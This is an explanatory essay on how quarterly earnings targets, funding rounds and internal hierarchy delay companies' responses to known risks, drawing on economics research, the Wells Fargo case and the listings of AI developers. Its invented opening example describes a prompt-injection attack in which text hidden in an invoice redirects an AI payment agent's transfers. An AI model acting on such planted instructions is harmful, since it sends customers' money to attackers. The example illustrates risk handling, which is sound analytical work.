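# How earnings pressure, internal politics and competition delay responses to risk in large companies and AI developers

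## How a large company turns a warning into action

Large companies often know about a danger for some time before they act. A customer complains, or a test gives an odd result, and weeks or years later the company fixes the product, recalls it or postpones a launch. The response delay is the time between the first credible warning inside a company and the action that reduces the risk. Finance and accounting researchers study the pressure to meet profit forecasts, which may lengthen this delay. Sociologists and management scholars study whether and how news moves up a hierarchy. The same questions now arise about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their executives say the technology could end in catastrophe.

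The delay in responding to a warning has four stages. Detection lasts from the warning's arrival until someone works out what it means. Escalation lasts until the warning reaches a person or committee with the authority to act on it. Decision lasts until they choose what to do, and action lasts until they have done it.

### One warning, followed through

In this invented example, a publicly listed company sells an AI agent that pays invoices. On 2 February, a customer's accountant complains that the agent sent money to an account nobody recognises. An engineer investigates between other jobs and finds after two weeks that a line of text hidden in an invoice can redirect the payment. This happened in 3 of 2,000 trial runs. A new version of the agent is due out on 25 March, and the engineer's colleagues have spent half a year on it. Raising the alarm may delay the release, and if the alarm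 is false, the colleagues will listen less carefully to the engineer's next warning.

The engineer tells the team's manager anyway, on 16 February. The company judges the manager on release dates, and the fault also reflects badly on the team's testing. The manager asks for more trials, which is reasonable but also delays a decision about the release. Three weeks later the trials confirm the fault, and the manager tells the risk officer, who has no product to ship and so less to lose. But a risk officer's influence depends on executives' patience, and this one has already raised two objections since New Year. The risk officer therefore spends two weeks estimating the problem's financial cost, then takes the problem on 23 March to the head of the division, who can postpone the release.

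If the executive postpones the release, the company will miss its profit forecast for the quarter and the executive could lose a bonus. The executive lets the release go ahead and puts the fault on the agenda of the next board meeting, on 22 April. The directors would rather not overrule a successful executive the day before the company announces its results. They also know that once the minutes record the warning, they can't say they hadn't heard it. They order a repair. Engineers rewrite and test the code, customers install it, and the hole is closed by 18 May.

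The whole process took 105 days: 14 for detection, 35 for escalation, 30 for decision and 26 for action. Nobody hid anything or refused to pass the warning on. But each person had something of their own to lose by moving quickly, and the customers who stood to lose from the delay weren't part of the discussions.

### The quarterly calendar

The dates in the story matter because a company with public shareholders works to a fixed timetable. In the United States it must publish accounts every three months, though a proposal would end that requirement. Around the start of a quarter, the finance department combines estimates from each division into an internal forecast. Many companies then publish guidance, a range within which they expect revenue or profit to fall. Analysts at banks and brokers make their own predictions, relying heavily on the guidance, and the average of those predictions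 is the consensus forecast. Sales completed even a day after the quarter ends count towards the next one. The company releases its results a few weeks into the new quarter and holds an earnings call, where executives take analysts' questions. The share price reacts at once, and much of the reaction depends on how far the results are from the consensus.

Suppose the invoice company has 500 million shares and an internal forecast of $515 million in first-quarter profit, or $1.03 a share. The analyst consensus is $1.02. Customers have agreed to take the new version before the end of March, and those deliveries account for $20 million of the profit. If the executive postpones the release by a month, profit falls to $495 million, or 99 cents a share, and the company misses the consensus by three cents. The company would earn almost all of the $20 million in the following quarter and lose very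 little over the year, but the earnings call on 23 April will cover only the first quarter's results.

Pay gives the people in the chain a personal stake in this timetable. Executives' bonuses commonly depend on profit or revenue targets, and much of their income comes as shares, some of which they receive only if the company reaches set results. In technology companies, much of the staff, including engineers, owns shares too. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, held its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, in November 2026. Its employees held an estimated $232 billion in combined equity at the time, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

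### Which AI developers report to public shareholders

Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have published quarterly results for years, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined them in June 2026. The first four have large businesses besides AI models, so postponing a model affects only part of their results.

Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026, and it has no older business to support it. Phillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that the company lost about $23 billion on revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter. Most of that loss was a non-cash accounting charge, and the operating loss, which excludes such items, was a little over $500 million. The heavier burden is roughly $900 billion in spending commitments, mostly for data centres and computing power, with about half due before the end of 2030. The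 company was expected to have about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the offering. That gives it time, but it needs much higher sales, and a model earns nothing while it is held back for safety testing.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to press the company. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release. Anthropic also has an unusual control structure, meant to protect its mission from this pressure. Neither the prediction nor the promise has been tested yet. Anthropic listed halfway through a quarter, and its first full set of results as a public company should come in early 2027.

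OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, remains unlisted. It filed preliminary papers for a share sale in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). By the end of that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might hold out for a trillion-dollar valuation. In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026 and gave a different reason. He told Fortune that with "everything happening with safety" this was a bad moment to go public, and that OpenAI had to be free to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders." *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) also noted choppy markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares after their early jump. Because safety and price were both reasons to wait, the postponement is little evidence of which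 OpenAI would choose if they conflicted. Altman's remark does show that the head of a frontier developer treats public shareholders as a constraint on safety decisions.

Two Chinese developers of large language models listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu began trading on 8 January at a valuation of about $7.1 billion, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), and MiniMax followed a day later at $9.2 billion, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which also build large models, had listed long before. Companies listed in Hong Kong have to report less often than those listed in the United States. HKEX, which runs the exchange, has long required a report on the first six months of the year, but has not required quarterly accounts from companies on its main board. Espinasse argued in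 *I don't know what you did last quarter* that it should. Zhipu and MiniMax may have to report more often in future. Both were preparing additional listings in mainland China, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), and mainland exchanges expect quarterly reports.

Companies that report less often can still face market pressure between reports. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型概念股走强 智谱涨超8%* (2026), a Chinese market bulletin, reported that Zhipu's shares were up more than 8 per cent on the morning of 1 December. On 17 July they had fallen by more than 16 per cent, in the same week that a rival, Moonshot, released a model that unsettled technology stocks worldwide. The timing doesn't prove that the launch caused the fall, but shareholders in a young AI company have more than profit to react to. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told China Daily that the core issue for the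 sector was "still how to accelerate development". A company that tells investors this encourages them to judge it by how fast it develops.

### What stands in for the quarterly report at an unlisted company

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had no public shareholders that July, but it had a timetable for going public. Its annual recurring revenue (what current subscriptions would bring in over a year) rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June, and the company took this as the sign to prepare a listing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). It released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July while finishing a funding round that could value it at over $30 billion. By September it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, according to a Chinese press report cited in Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files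 Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. It was also considering a second listing in Shanghai, which Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) attributes partly to its need for cash.

A funding round can put pressure on a company much as an earnings call does. A company that spends more than it earns must keep raising money, and investors value it on recent revenue growth, the number of users and how its newest model compares with its rivals. A warning that arrives in the weeks before a round is harder to act on than the same warning a month after the company has received the money. User targets create pressure over shorter periods. If a safety change makes a chatbot less pleasant to use, the daily user count drops long before the accounts show any effect. A launch date works like an earnings forecast, because once the company has given it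 to customers and partners, everyone can see whether the company meets it.

Companies that have not yet listed also make forecasts, though fewer people see them. According to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026), StepFun, another Chinese developer, took in nearly 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected about 1.2 billion in 2026. The article reported in June that the company was close to filing for its own Hong Kong listing. Investors who bought in because of the 2026 forecast will want to know whether the company is on track to meet it.

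Some differences between unlisted and public companies favour caution. An unlisted company with money in the bank can postpone a funding round, whereas a public company's reporting dates are fixed. An unlisted company's executives can also explain a delayed launch to a dozen investors in confidence. The terms of an investment can reduce the pressure a good deal further. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026) reported that when the developer DeepSeek first took outside money, in June 2026, its commercial investors accepted a five-year lock-up and no votes. A state-backed fund got votes and no lock-up. Investors who can neither sell nor vote have little influence over a launch date. But DeepSeek reportedly raised the money to keep its researchers from leaving for rivals, and it offered them stock options, which gave them a financial stake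 in the company. Competition for staff therefore restored some of the pressure that the investment terms had reduced.

An unlisted developer can still be exposed to the stock market through its listed investors. The report that OpenAI might postpone its listing lowered the share price of SoftBank, one of its large investors, as Dina noted.

### Harmful delay, reasonable waiting and hindsight

Some waiting is good practice. Most odd test results have ordinary explanations, and a company that withdrew a product at every complaint would withdraw many sound products and lead customers to ignore its recalls. It is hard to tell this kind of waiting from the harmful kind, but simple arithmetic helps.

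Let p be the chance that a fault is real, H the harm it does each week, w the weeks that further testing would take, and C the cost of acting. Acting at once costs C whether or not the fault is real. Waiting for the test costs p × (H × w + C), since the harm and the remedy arise only if the fault turns out to be real. Waiting is therefore the cheaper choice as long as

p × H × w < (1 − p) × C.

If the invoice agent's fraud costs customers $1 million a week, testing takes three weeks, and acting costs $10 million in refunds and lost business, waiting is the better choice until p reaches about 77 per cent. In February, 3 runs in 2,000 had looked odd and nobody had re-examined them. The manager could reasonably have put p at one half, and the request for more trials was right. By 9 March the trials had confirmed the fault, and the company had no more evidence to wait for. Apart from the time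 needed for the repair, the 70 days that followed were harmful delay.

In the example, customers suffer the harm while the company bears the cost of acting. If the company counts only a tenth of its customers' losses, its threshold for acting rises from 77 to 97 per cent, and it will wait long after it should have acted, believing that it is right to do so. If three weeks of waiting could instead cause a billion dollars' worth of damage, the threshold drops from 77 to about 1 per cent. When the possible damage is that large, being unsure is no longer a reason to wait, and frontier AI developers say that some of the dangers they deal with are far larger. The calculation also leaves out inexpensive partial measures. The invoice company could have required a human to approve payments to new accounts from 16 February while it continued testing.

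All this depends on judging p by what people knew at the time, which is hard to do afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people the same account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and telling some of them how it ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than those who didn't. An investigator who reads the engineer's note of 16 February after a large fraud also knows the outcome, so "3 of 2,000" looks like an obvious warning, even though it was one line among many in February.

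Selection makes this worse. If a company receives 200 warnings a year that look about as serious as the accountant's complaint, and four of them are followed by disasters, inquiries will study those four, find a memo in every file, and correctly report that the company ignored a warning each time. Nobody writes up the warnings that came to nothing, so a reader can't tell whether the four memos stood out from the rest. Warnings that the company acted on promptly are missing too, because a disaster that didn't happen leads to no inquiry, which makes companies look slower than they are.

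Case studies can still show where a warning stopped, who held it and what reasons they gave, and documents written before the outcome are much better evidence than later memories. But case studies can't establish how common harmful delay is or whether financial pressure caused it. That requires comparing companies under more pressure with companies under less. Future investigators of Anthropic will have its filing for the share sale, which devoted 93 pages to risk factors, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). If one of those risks comes about, the page describing it will look like a warning the company ignored, and hardly anyone will count the other risks in the filing.

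## Why quarterly earnings targets lead managers to put off costs

The executive at the invoice company let a faulty release go ahead because postponing it meant missing the quarter's profit forecast. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers will sacrifice the company's future for current profit even when investors recognize that the profits are inflated. Many economists in the 1980s doubted that a manager who cared about the share price would do this. They argued that investors learn to recognize inflated profits, so the way to a high share price is to run the company well.

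### Borrowing from the next quarter

Stein begins with n, the profit a company would earn in a quarter if the manager did nothing to improve the figure. Part of any change in n will last, such as the profit from a new group of regular customers, and part is luck. Nobody can tell which is which. Investors who see profit rise by a dollar therefore raise their forecasts for every later quarter by only a fraction of a dollar, α₀. The fraction depends on k, the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the temporary ones:

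α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

When k is a half, so is α₀, and an extra dollar of profit today adds 50 cents to expected profit in each future quarter. A permanent stream of α₀ dollars a quarter is worth α₀/r dollars now, where r is the return investors require per quarter. If r is 2.5 per cent, the extra dollar raises the company's market value by $20.

The manager has ways to find that extra dollar. Stein's examples include spending less on looking after existing clients, and setting prices too high at the cost of market share. The manager adds b to this quarter's profit and gives up c(b) in the next, so the company reports

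eₜ = nₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r, which is no bargain, and each further dollar costs more, because the manager gives up the least valuable spending first. A manager who cared only about the company's long-run value would borrow nothing. But Stein's manager owns shares, sells a fraction π of them at the market price P just after the results, and keeps the rest. The manager chooses b to maximise

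eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

One more borrowed dollar raises profit by 1 and the price by α₀/r, of which the manager counts π. It also lowers next quarter's profit by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar borrowed. The manager counts 1 − π of that loss, discounted by a quarter. Borrowing stops where the gain equals the loss:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/r]

If π is zero, the right-hand side is 1 + r and the manager borrows nothing. If the manager sells just 5 per cent of the shares, and α₀ and r have the values above, the right-hand side is 2.16, so the manager will give up as much as $2.16 next quarter to report one more dollar now.

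Investors can work this out too, and they subtract the usual amount of borrowing before they make their forecasts. Suppose managers usually borrow $10 million a quarter, which lowers the next quarter's earnings by $16 million. A company that does this every quarter reports $6 million less each quarter than if it had never started, and investors allow for that. If a manager stops, the company must still absorb the old $16 million cost that quarter, without a new $10 million to offset it. Investors, still assuming the usual borrowing, conclude that the underlying business has earned $10 million less. If they value the company at $20 per dollar of earnings, they take $200 million off its value. Smith likewise argues in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6* that if a manager refrained, the market would go on correcting for manipulation that wasn't there. Everyone would do better if managers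 never borrowed and investors trusted them not to, but each manager would then gain by borrowing. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma.

Managers can raise current earnings at the expense of later ones only if outsiders can't easily see them doing it. Investors can spot a cancelled factory, so Stein expected managers to cut visible investment least and to save on items counted within ordinary running costs. Much safety work falls into this category, including testing, maintenance and the time engineers spend on old faults.

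The model also implies that young companies face less pressure, because their current profits reveal little about their future. This seems to apply to loss-making AI developers, but their investors watch revenue growth and user numbers instead, and managers can also raise those at the expense of later results. Stein adds that a company that expects to need new money from shareholders behaves as if π were high. Anthropic could be in that position, since its spending commitments far exceed its cash.

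### A repair that costs four cents a share

Putting off a safety repair is borrowing in Stein's sense. Another invented company has 500 million shares, trading at $60 each. Analysts expect a profit of $1.00 a share for the quarter, and the company is on course for $1.02. Then engineers find a fault that would cost $20 million to repair, or 4 cents a share. If the company repairs it this quarter, it will report 98 cents and miss the forecast by 2 cents. The shares will then fall by 3 per cent, taking $900 million off the company's market value until later results reassure investors. Waiting a quarter would add $50 million to the expected harm from the fault.

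With the values used above, Stein's formula accounts for $400 million of the $900 million that investors take off the company's value in response to a $20 million expense. The rest is a penalty for missing the forecast at all. In *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Duke finance professor John Graham explained that investors believe every company manages its earnings to hit the target, so they suspect that a company that still misses has wider problems. He compared a small miss to seeing one cockroach, which means there are a hundred more behind the wall.

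Let a be the weight the manager puts on today's share price, and 1 − a the weight on the later harm. The manager delays the repair if

900a > 50(1 − a)

Adding 50a to both sides gives 950a > 50, so the manager delays whenever a is above about 5.3 per cent. In Stein's terms, the manager delays if he or she plans to sell more than one share in 19 after the results. A manager who cares almost entirely about the long run can therefore still put off the repair, even though the extra harm from delay is two and a half times the cost of the repair.

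Whether the manager delays the repair depends on how close the company is to its forecast. A company on course for $1.10 could pay for the repair, still beat the forecast and escape the penalty. If the shares lost only the $400 million that Stein's formula predicts, the manager would delay only if a exceeded 11 per cent. The decision also depends on the size of the danger. If the expected harm is $1 billion a quarter, the manager delays only if a exceeds 53 per cent. Earnings pressure should therefore delay action most when the risk is moderate and earnings are close to the forecast. The company could also tell investors about the repair so that they could add the 4 cents back, but that would reveal a dangerous fault to its customers and their lawyers.

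### What finance chiefs say they would do

Graham's explanation came out of *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), which surveyed 401 financial executives in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Its best-known question was how large "a sacrifice in value" the executive's firm would make to avoid "a bumpy earnings path". Seventy-eight per cent said their firm would give up some value for smoother earnings (52 per cent a small amount, 24 per cent a moderate amount and 2 per cent a large amount).

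Another of their questions, closer to the repair example, described a company that seems likely to miss its target as the quarter ends, and listed legal steps it could take. About 80 per cent of respondents agreed that their own company might cut discretionary spending, for which the questionnaire gave research, advertising and maintenance as examples. Delaying a new project, even at a small cost in value, was a possibility for 55 per cent, but only 8 per cent said their company might alter an accounting assumption. One finance chief explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions, which would include postponing a repair.

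Graham and colleagues also asked the executives about a hypothetical project that would return 16 per cent at a company whose cost of capital was 12 per cent. On average, the executives put the chance that they would go ahead at 80 per cent if earnings would still meet the consensus forecast exactly, and at 59 per cent if the project would make the company miss it by 10 cents a share. The effect of missing the forecast is the 21-point drop, because some executives would have rejected the project anyway. Technology companies were more sensitive to the miss, with an average chance of 51 per cent compared with 61 per cent at other companies.

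The survey recorded what executives said their companies might do, and only about a tenth of those approached responded. Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, because people tend to understate behaviour that reflects badly on them. The true figures could also be lower. Many of the executives disliked the forecasting game, and Campbell Harvey, one of the researchers, suggested that they had been so frank in order to draw attention to it. The survey also grouped maintenance with research and advertising, so it can't show how many executives would have cut safety work.

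The stock market can't be the whole explanation, either. Among the 46 private companies in the survey, 86 per cent of those that answered said they might cut discretionary spending to reach a target. Only 14 per cent would sacrifice nothing for smooth profits, compared with 22 per cent of public companies. The private sample is too small for these differences to mean much, but the private companies in it were no more patient than the public ones. One finance chief at a private company smoothed profits to avoid worrying the bank. Another said that private companies manage their earnings before they go public, which is relevant to OpenAI and Moonshot because both are preparing to list.

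### Profits that land just above the forecast

If managers do what they told Graham and colleagues, profits should cluster just above analysts' forecasts. Terry (2022), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that among 4,703 American public companies between 2003 and 2018, annual profits were unusually often at or just above the forecast and rarely just below it. This pattern alone could be harmless. Most of the finance chiefs whom Graham and colleagues interviewed steer analysts towards a number below the company's internal target, which would produce some of the clustering without any cuts.

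Terry therefore compared companies that just met the forecast with companies that just missed it. Research and development (R&D) spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at those that just met it, and their patents grew 23 points less over the next four years. Spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly differ between the two groups. Accounting rules probably explain the contrast, because a company deducts R&D from profit at once but spreads the cost of a factory over years. Chief executives and finance chiefs who just met the forecast also earned 3.6 per cent more than those who just missed it, and were 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave within the next year. On average, about 12 per cent left in that time.

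Terry warns against treating these gaps as the effect of meeting a forecast. Cutting research does less harm to a company with a strong underlying business, so strong companies meet their forecasts more often. The jump at the forecast is good evidence that managers adjust real spending to meet it, but a poor measure of how much they cut overall.

To estimate the effect on the economy, Terry built a model in which managers spend too much on research because they enjoy running big programmes. Boards let forecasts put pressure on managers because it curbs this overspending, which makes the average company worth about 1 per cent more. But research also benefits other companies and the public, so in the model the pressure slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers welfare by the equivalent of about 1 per cent of consumption.

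So the pressure benefits shareholders in Terry's model but harms them in Stein's. If Terry is right, directors have no reason of their own to relieve it, even when it harms outsiders. His argument about research may not apply to safety, though. Managers may well overspend on a prestigious laboratory, but few overspend on valve inspections to gain status, so there is probably less waste for the pressure to remove.

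Another explanation is that some cuts are signals to investors. According to *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (2026), managers may cut investment after a fall in the share price because the cut raises reported profit and so helps persuade investors that the trouble is temporary. Investors would then learn something from the cut, which they don't in Stein's model, but the company would still not do the work it had stopped funding.

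### Wells Fargo's cross-sell figure

Companies also give investors numbers other than profit to follow. In every quarterly and annual report from 2014 to mid-2016, Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, published its "cross-sell metric", the average number of its products that a retail household held. In its 2014 annual report, the bank called the strategy behind the metric "key to our ability to grow revenue and earnings".

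In the branches, the strategy meant sales goals that rose every year. Wells Fargo's independent directors later had lawyers investigate. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that some senior bankers in Los Angeles and Arizona called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales. Many employees believed that missing a goal could cost them their jobs. Some opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, in some cases by forging signatures.

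The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued Carrie Tolstedt, who began running Wells Fargo's retail division in 2007. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2020), the division based each year's sales goals on the previous year's sales, including the fraudulent ones, so employees who had cheated to reach one goal faced a higher one the next year.

There were several warnings. Regional leaders told Tolstedt and her deputies that the goals were too high and produced accounts nobody used. Allegations of sales misconduct rose fairly steadily from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2013. The share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a token sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. The division fired more than 1,000 people for sales misconduct in 2012 and again in 2013. In October 2013 the *Los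 Angeles Times* reported some of the dismissals, and two months later it described forged signatures and credit cards ordered without permission.

The bank responded, but slowly. It reduced the growth of its sales goals from 2013, and both the allegations and the proportion of unused accounts began to fall. Management first presented sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk in 2014. But the bank kept the goals until September 2016, when it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. According to *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), the penalties covered 1.5 million bank accounts and 565,000 credit cards opened without customers' consent. The directors learned only through those settlements that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people.

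The length of the delay depends on which warning counts as the first credible one. It was nine years if measured from the rise in allegations in 2007, but scattered complaints in a bank that size could have been ordinary misconduct. Even the 1,000 or so dismissals a year were only about 1 per cent of the bankers, which helps explain why the chief executive, John Stumpf, kept blaming a few bad employees. By the end of 2012, though, the bank had evidence from the dismissals, the unused accounts and the objections of its own regional leaders that the sales goals were the problem. Measured from then, a fair estimate of the delay is almost four years.

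Publishing the sales metric gave managers a reason to delay correcting it. The SEC alleges that Tolstedt refused to change how the bank measured sales because she feared the effect on the metric. Unused debit cards could stay in the count for up to four years. The division at times postponed clearing out unused accounts until something else was raising the metric, so that investors wouldn't notice the drop. Managers in Stein's model face the same problem, because once a figure is inflated, the first accurate quarter looks like bad news about the business.

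Tolstedt settled in 2023 for a $3 million penalty (SEC, 2023), so no trial tested these allegations. The bank's directors mainly blamed the sales culture and the retail division's freedom to run itself. They weren't neutral, since an influential adviser to shareholders was recommending votes against all twelve directors who had served through the scandal. A bank with no outside shareholders could have set itself the same goals. The case does show that managers had a published figure to protect and, if the SEC is right, put off corrective steps to protect it. The delay was also expensive. In February 2020 the bank agreed to a combined $3 billion settlement with the SEC and the Department of Justice (SEC, 2020).

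### Roe's objection, and what is left of the mechanism

Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks people blame the stock market for far too much. In *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022), he asked what the American economy would look like if the stock market made companies as short-sighted as critics claim. Corporate research would be shrinking, companies would be running out of cash as they bought back their own shares, and investment in buildings and equipment would be falling faster in the United States than in Europe and Japan, where large companies depend less on stock markets.

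None of this has happened. American companies' research spending has grown faster than the economy for decades. Companies have paid out a great deal to shareholders but borrowed about as much, and their cash holdings are close to record levels as a share of assets. Investment in buildings and equipment has fallen more slowly in the United States than in Europe and Japan. Roe concedes that investment might have been higher without pressure from the stock market, but he argues that anyone who wants costly reforms should first show that the problem is severe.

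Roe also argues, in *Stock Market Short-Termism* (2022), that findings from studies of some companies need not hold for the economy as a whole. If one company drops a good project because of its share price, for example, a private company or a start-up may pick it up.

This is a strong reply to the claim that quarterly reporting is ruining the American economy, but a much weaker one to the claim that a company near its forecast will put off a repair. If a company abandons a research idea, another can take it up, but nobody else can fix a fault in the company's product. Thousands of repairs, each a few months late, would hardly show in fifty years of national investment figures, and neither would Terry's 0.05 percentage points of growth. Roe's data also cover equipment and research, which companies report separately. Stein had warned in 1989 that such figures are a poor test, because managers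 have least reason to cut spending that investors can easily see. But a theory about spending that nobody can see is hard to prove wrong, so researchers who want to test it on safety have to count consequences such as injuries and pollution.

Roe's other argument does change the analysis. In *Missing the Target*, he contends that when companies damage the environment or mistreat people, the cause is more often selfishness than a short time horizon. In the repair example, a completely patient manager, with a equal to zero, saves about $500,000 in interest by keeping the $20 million for another quarter. If the company will eventually pay for all of the $50 million of harm, the manager repairs the fault at once. If the company will pay for less than 1 per cent of it, even this patient manager waits, and does the same each quarter, because nearly all of the harm falls on other people.

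In most real cases the company pays for some of the harm, and then selfishness and impatience reinforce each other. Suppose it pays a tenth, or $5 million. The patient manager still repairs the fault immediately, but the weight on today's share price needed to cause a delay drops from 5.3 per cent to about 0.55 per cent. A manager who plans to sell one share in 180 after the results would put the repair off.

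## What earnings pressure does to safety: the measurements

Companies don't publish what they spend on safety or when they put off repairs. American employers do have to log injuries, and factories have to report much of their pollution, so researchers have compared these records with the companies' profits and analysts' forecasts. The comparisons can show whether safety gets worse when a profit target is just within reach, as it should if managers raise current earnings at the expense of later quarters in the way Stein described. Because the records measure harm, researchers can't use them to work out how long a company took to respond to a risk.

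### Injuries at companies that just meet the forecast

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected from employers between 2002 and 2011. They matched each workplace to the listed company that owned it, excluding financial firms and regulated industries. Their sample had 35,350 yearly records from 868 companies, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

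Caskey and Ozel then compared each company's profit with the consensus forecast. They focused on companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because a company that had cut something to reach the forecast would probably fall in that range.

The median workplace at those companies recorded 4.24 injuries and illnesses a year for every 100 workers, compared with 3.69 at the other companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. In a factory with 145 workers, the difference is slightly less than one extra injury or illness a year.

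The two medians are 15 per cent apart. Caskey and Ozel's estimates ranged from 5 to 15 per cent after they adjusted for other differences between the companies and their workplaces, and their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, gives roughly 12. The true effect of the pressure could be larger, because some companies are in the wrong group. The unpressured group includes any company that cut its maintenance budget but still missed its forecast by a cent, and the suspects include any that met their forecast by luck.

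Caskey and Ozel looked for two ways in which a company might raise its profit slightly at the expense of its workers' safety. The first is to get more work out of the same people, who then hurry, skip precautions or go without rest. At companies that just met the forecast, a 10 per cent rise in production per worker was associated with about 1 per cent more injuries than at other companies. At that rate, heavier workloads explain only a small part of a 12 per cent gap in injuries, although a yearly average would not show two weeks of much heavier work before the accounts close.

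The company could also spend less on training, supervision and upkeep. Company accounts don't list safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel estimated each company's normal overhead spending and measured how far actual spending fell below it. At companies that just met the forecast, larger shortfalls were associated with more injuries. But overhead also includes advertising and office salaries, so this can't show that the companies cut safety spending in particular.

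The link was weaker where injuries cost the company more. Among companies that just met the forecast, injury rates were about 6.4 per cent lower where unions, which negotiate and enforce safety rules, were strong. They were 4.8 per cent lower in states with expensive workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, because an employer's premium rises when more of its workers are injured. Companies with a lot of government business also had fewer injuries, probably because public agencies can turn away bidders with poor safety records. All these companies had forecasts to meet too, so the pattern fits Roe's view that selfishness is more often to blame than impatience.

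### Pollution near the forecast

Pollution is a closer comparison than worker injuries for a product that harms people outside the company, because a factory's neighbours have less influence over it than its workers do. Injured workers can complain, claim compensation or leave.

*Gone with the wind*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, examines sulphur dioxide emissions from the factories of listed Chinese manufacturers between 2003 and 2012. Factories remove the gas with scrubbers, which are costly to run and easy to switch off until an inspector is due. When the parent company had narrowly met its earnings forecast, its factories released 0.257 kilograms more of the gas for every 1,000 yuan of output, or 26.7 per cent more than average, according to Smith School of Business' *Profit vs Planet*. The saving was only 0.4 to 1.4 cents a share, according to the school's *Cooking the Books, Cooking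 the Planet*, but that can be enough for a company one cent short of its forecast to meet it.

The increase was smaller where the authorities were watching, such as in zones set up to control acid rain and in Beijing around the 2008 Olympics. It was larger at factories that mattered to the local economy and at companies owned by the central government, over which local inspectors had little power. Privately owned companies showed no increase. Forecasts therefore seem to have raised emissions in China only where enforcement was weak.

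American companies released about 15 per cent more toxic chemicals in years when they just met the earnings forecast than in years when they missed it or beat it comfortably, according to research described in UCLA Anderson Review. Factories report these releases themselves, months later. The researchers found no such increase in sulphur dioxide, which American regulators monitor in real time. Companies with better environmental ratings raised their toxic releases by more than companies with poor ones, possibly because a good record allows a company one bad year before anyone looks into it.

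Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared the greenhouse gas emissions of listed and private American companies from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or to be penalized by the environmental regulator. Private companies backed by investment firms were no cleaner than listed ones, so leaving the stock market doesn't necessarily make a company more careful.

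Some shareholders instead push companies to pollute less. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) tracked individual chemicals at individual plants and found that companies reduced their production-related emissions after environmental activist investors targeted them.

### When analysts make workplaces safer

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies covered by more analysts had lower injury rates. Analysts write the forecasts, so more coverage might have been expected to increase pressure and injuries. The study used the same OSHA records, with 31,336 yearly observations from 1,856 companies. In its simplest calculation, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage lowered the injury rate by 1.27 cases per 100 workers, or about 16 per cent of the average.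 The study's estimates varied about fourfold, depending on which other differences it allowed for.

This correlation could arise because analysts prefer to follow well-run companies. Bradley and colleagues therefore looked for companies that lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to safety. When a brokerage closes, its analysts stop covering all their companies. When two brokerages merge and each has an analyst on the same company, one of them usually leaves. They found eight closures and eight mergers, and measured how injuries at the affected workplaces changed from the three years before each event to the three years after. They then subtracted the change at similar workplaces whose companies hadn't lost an analyst this way.

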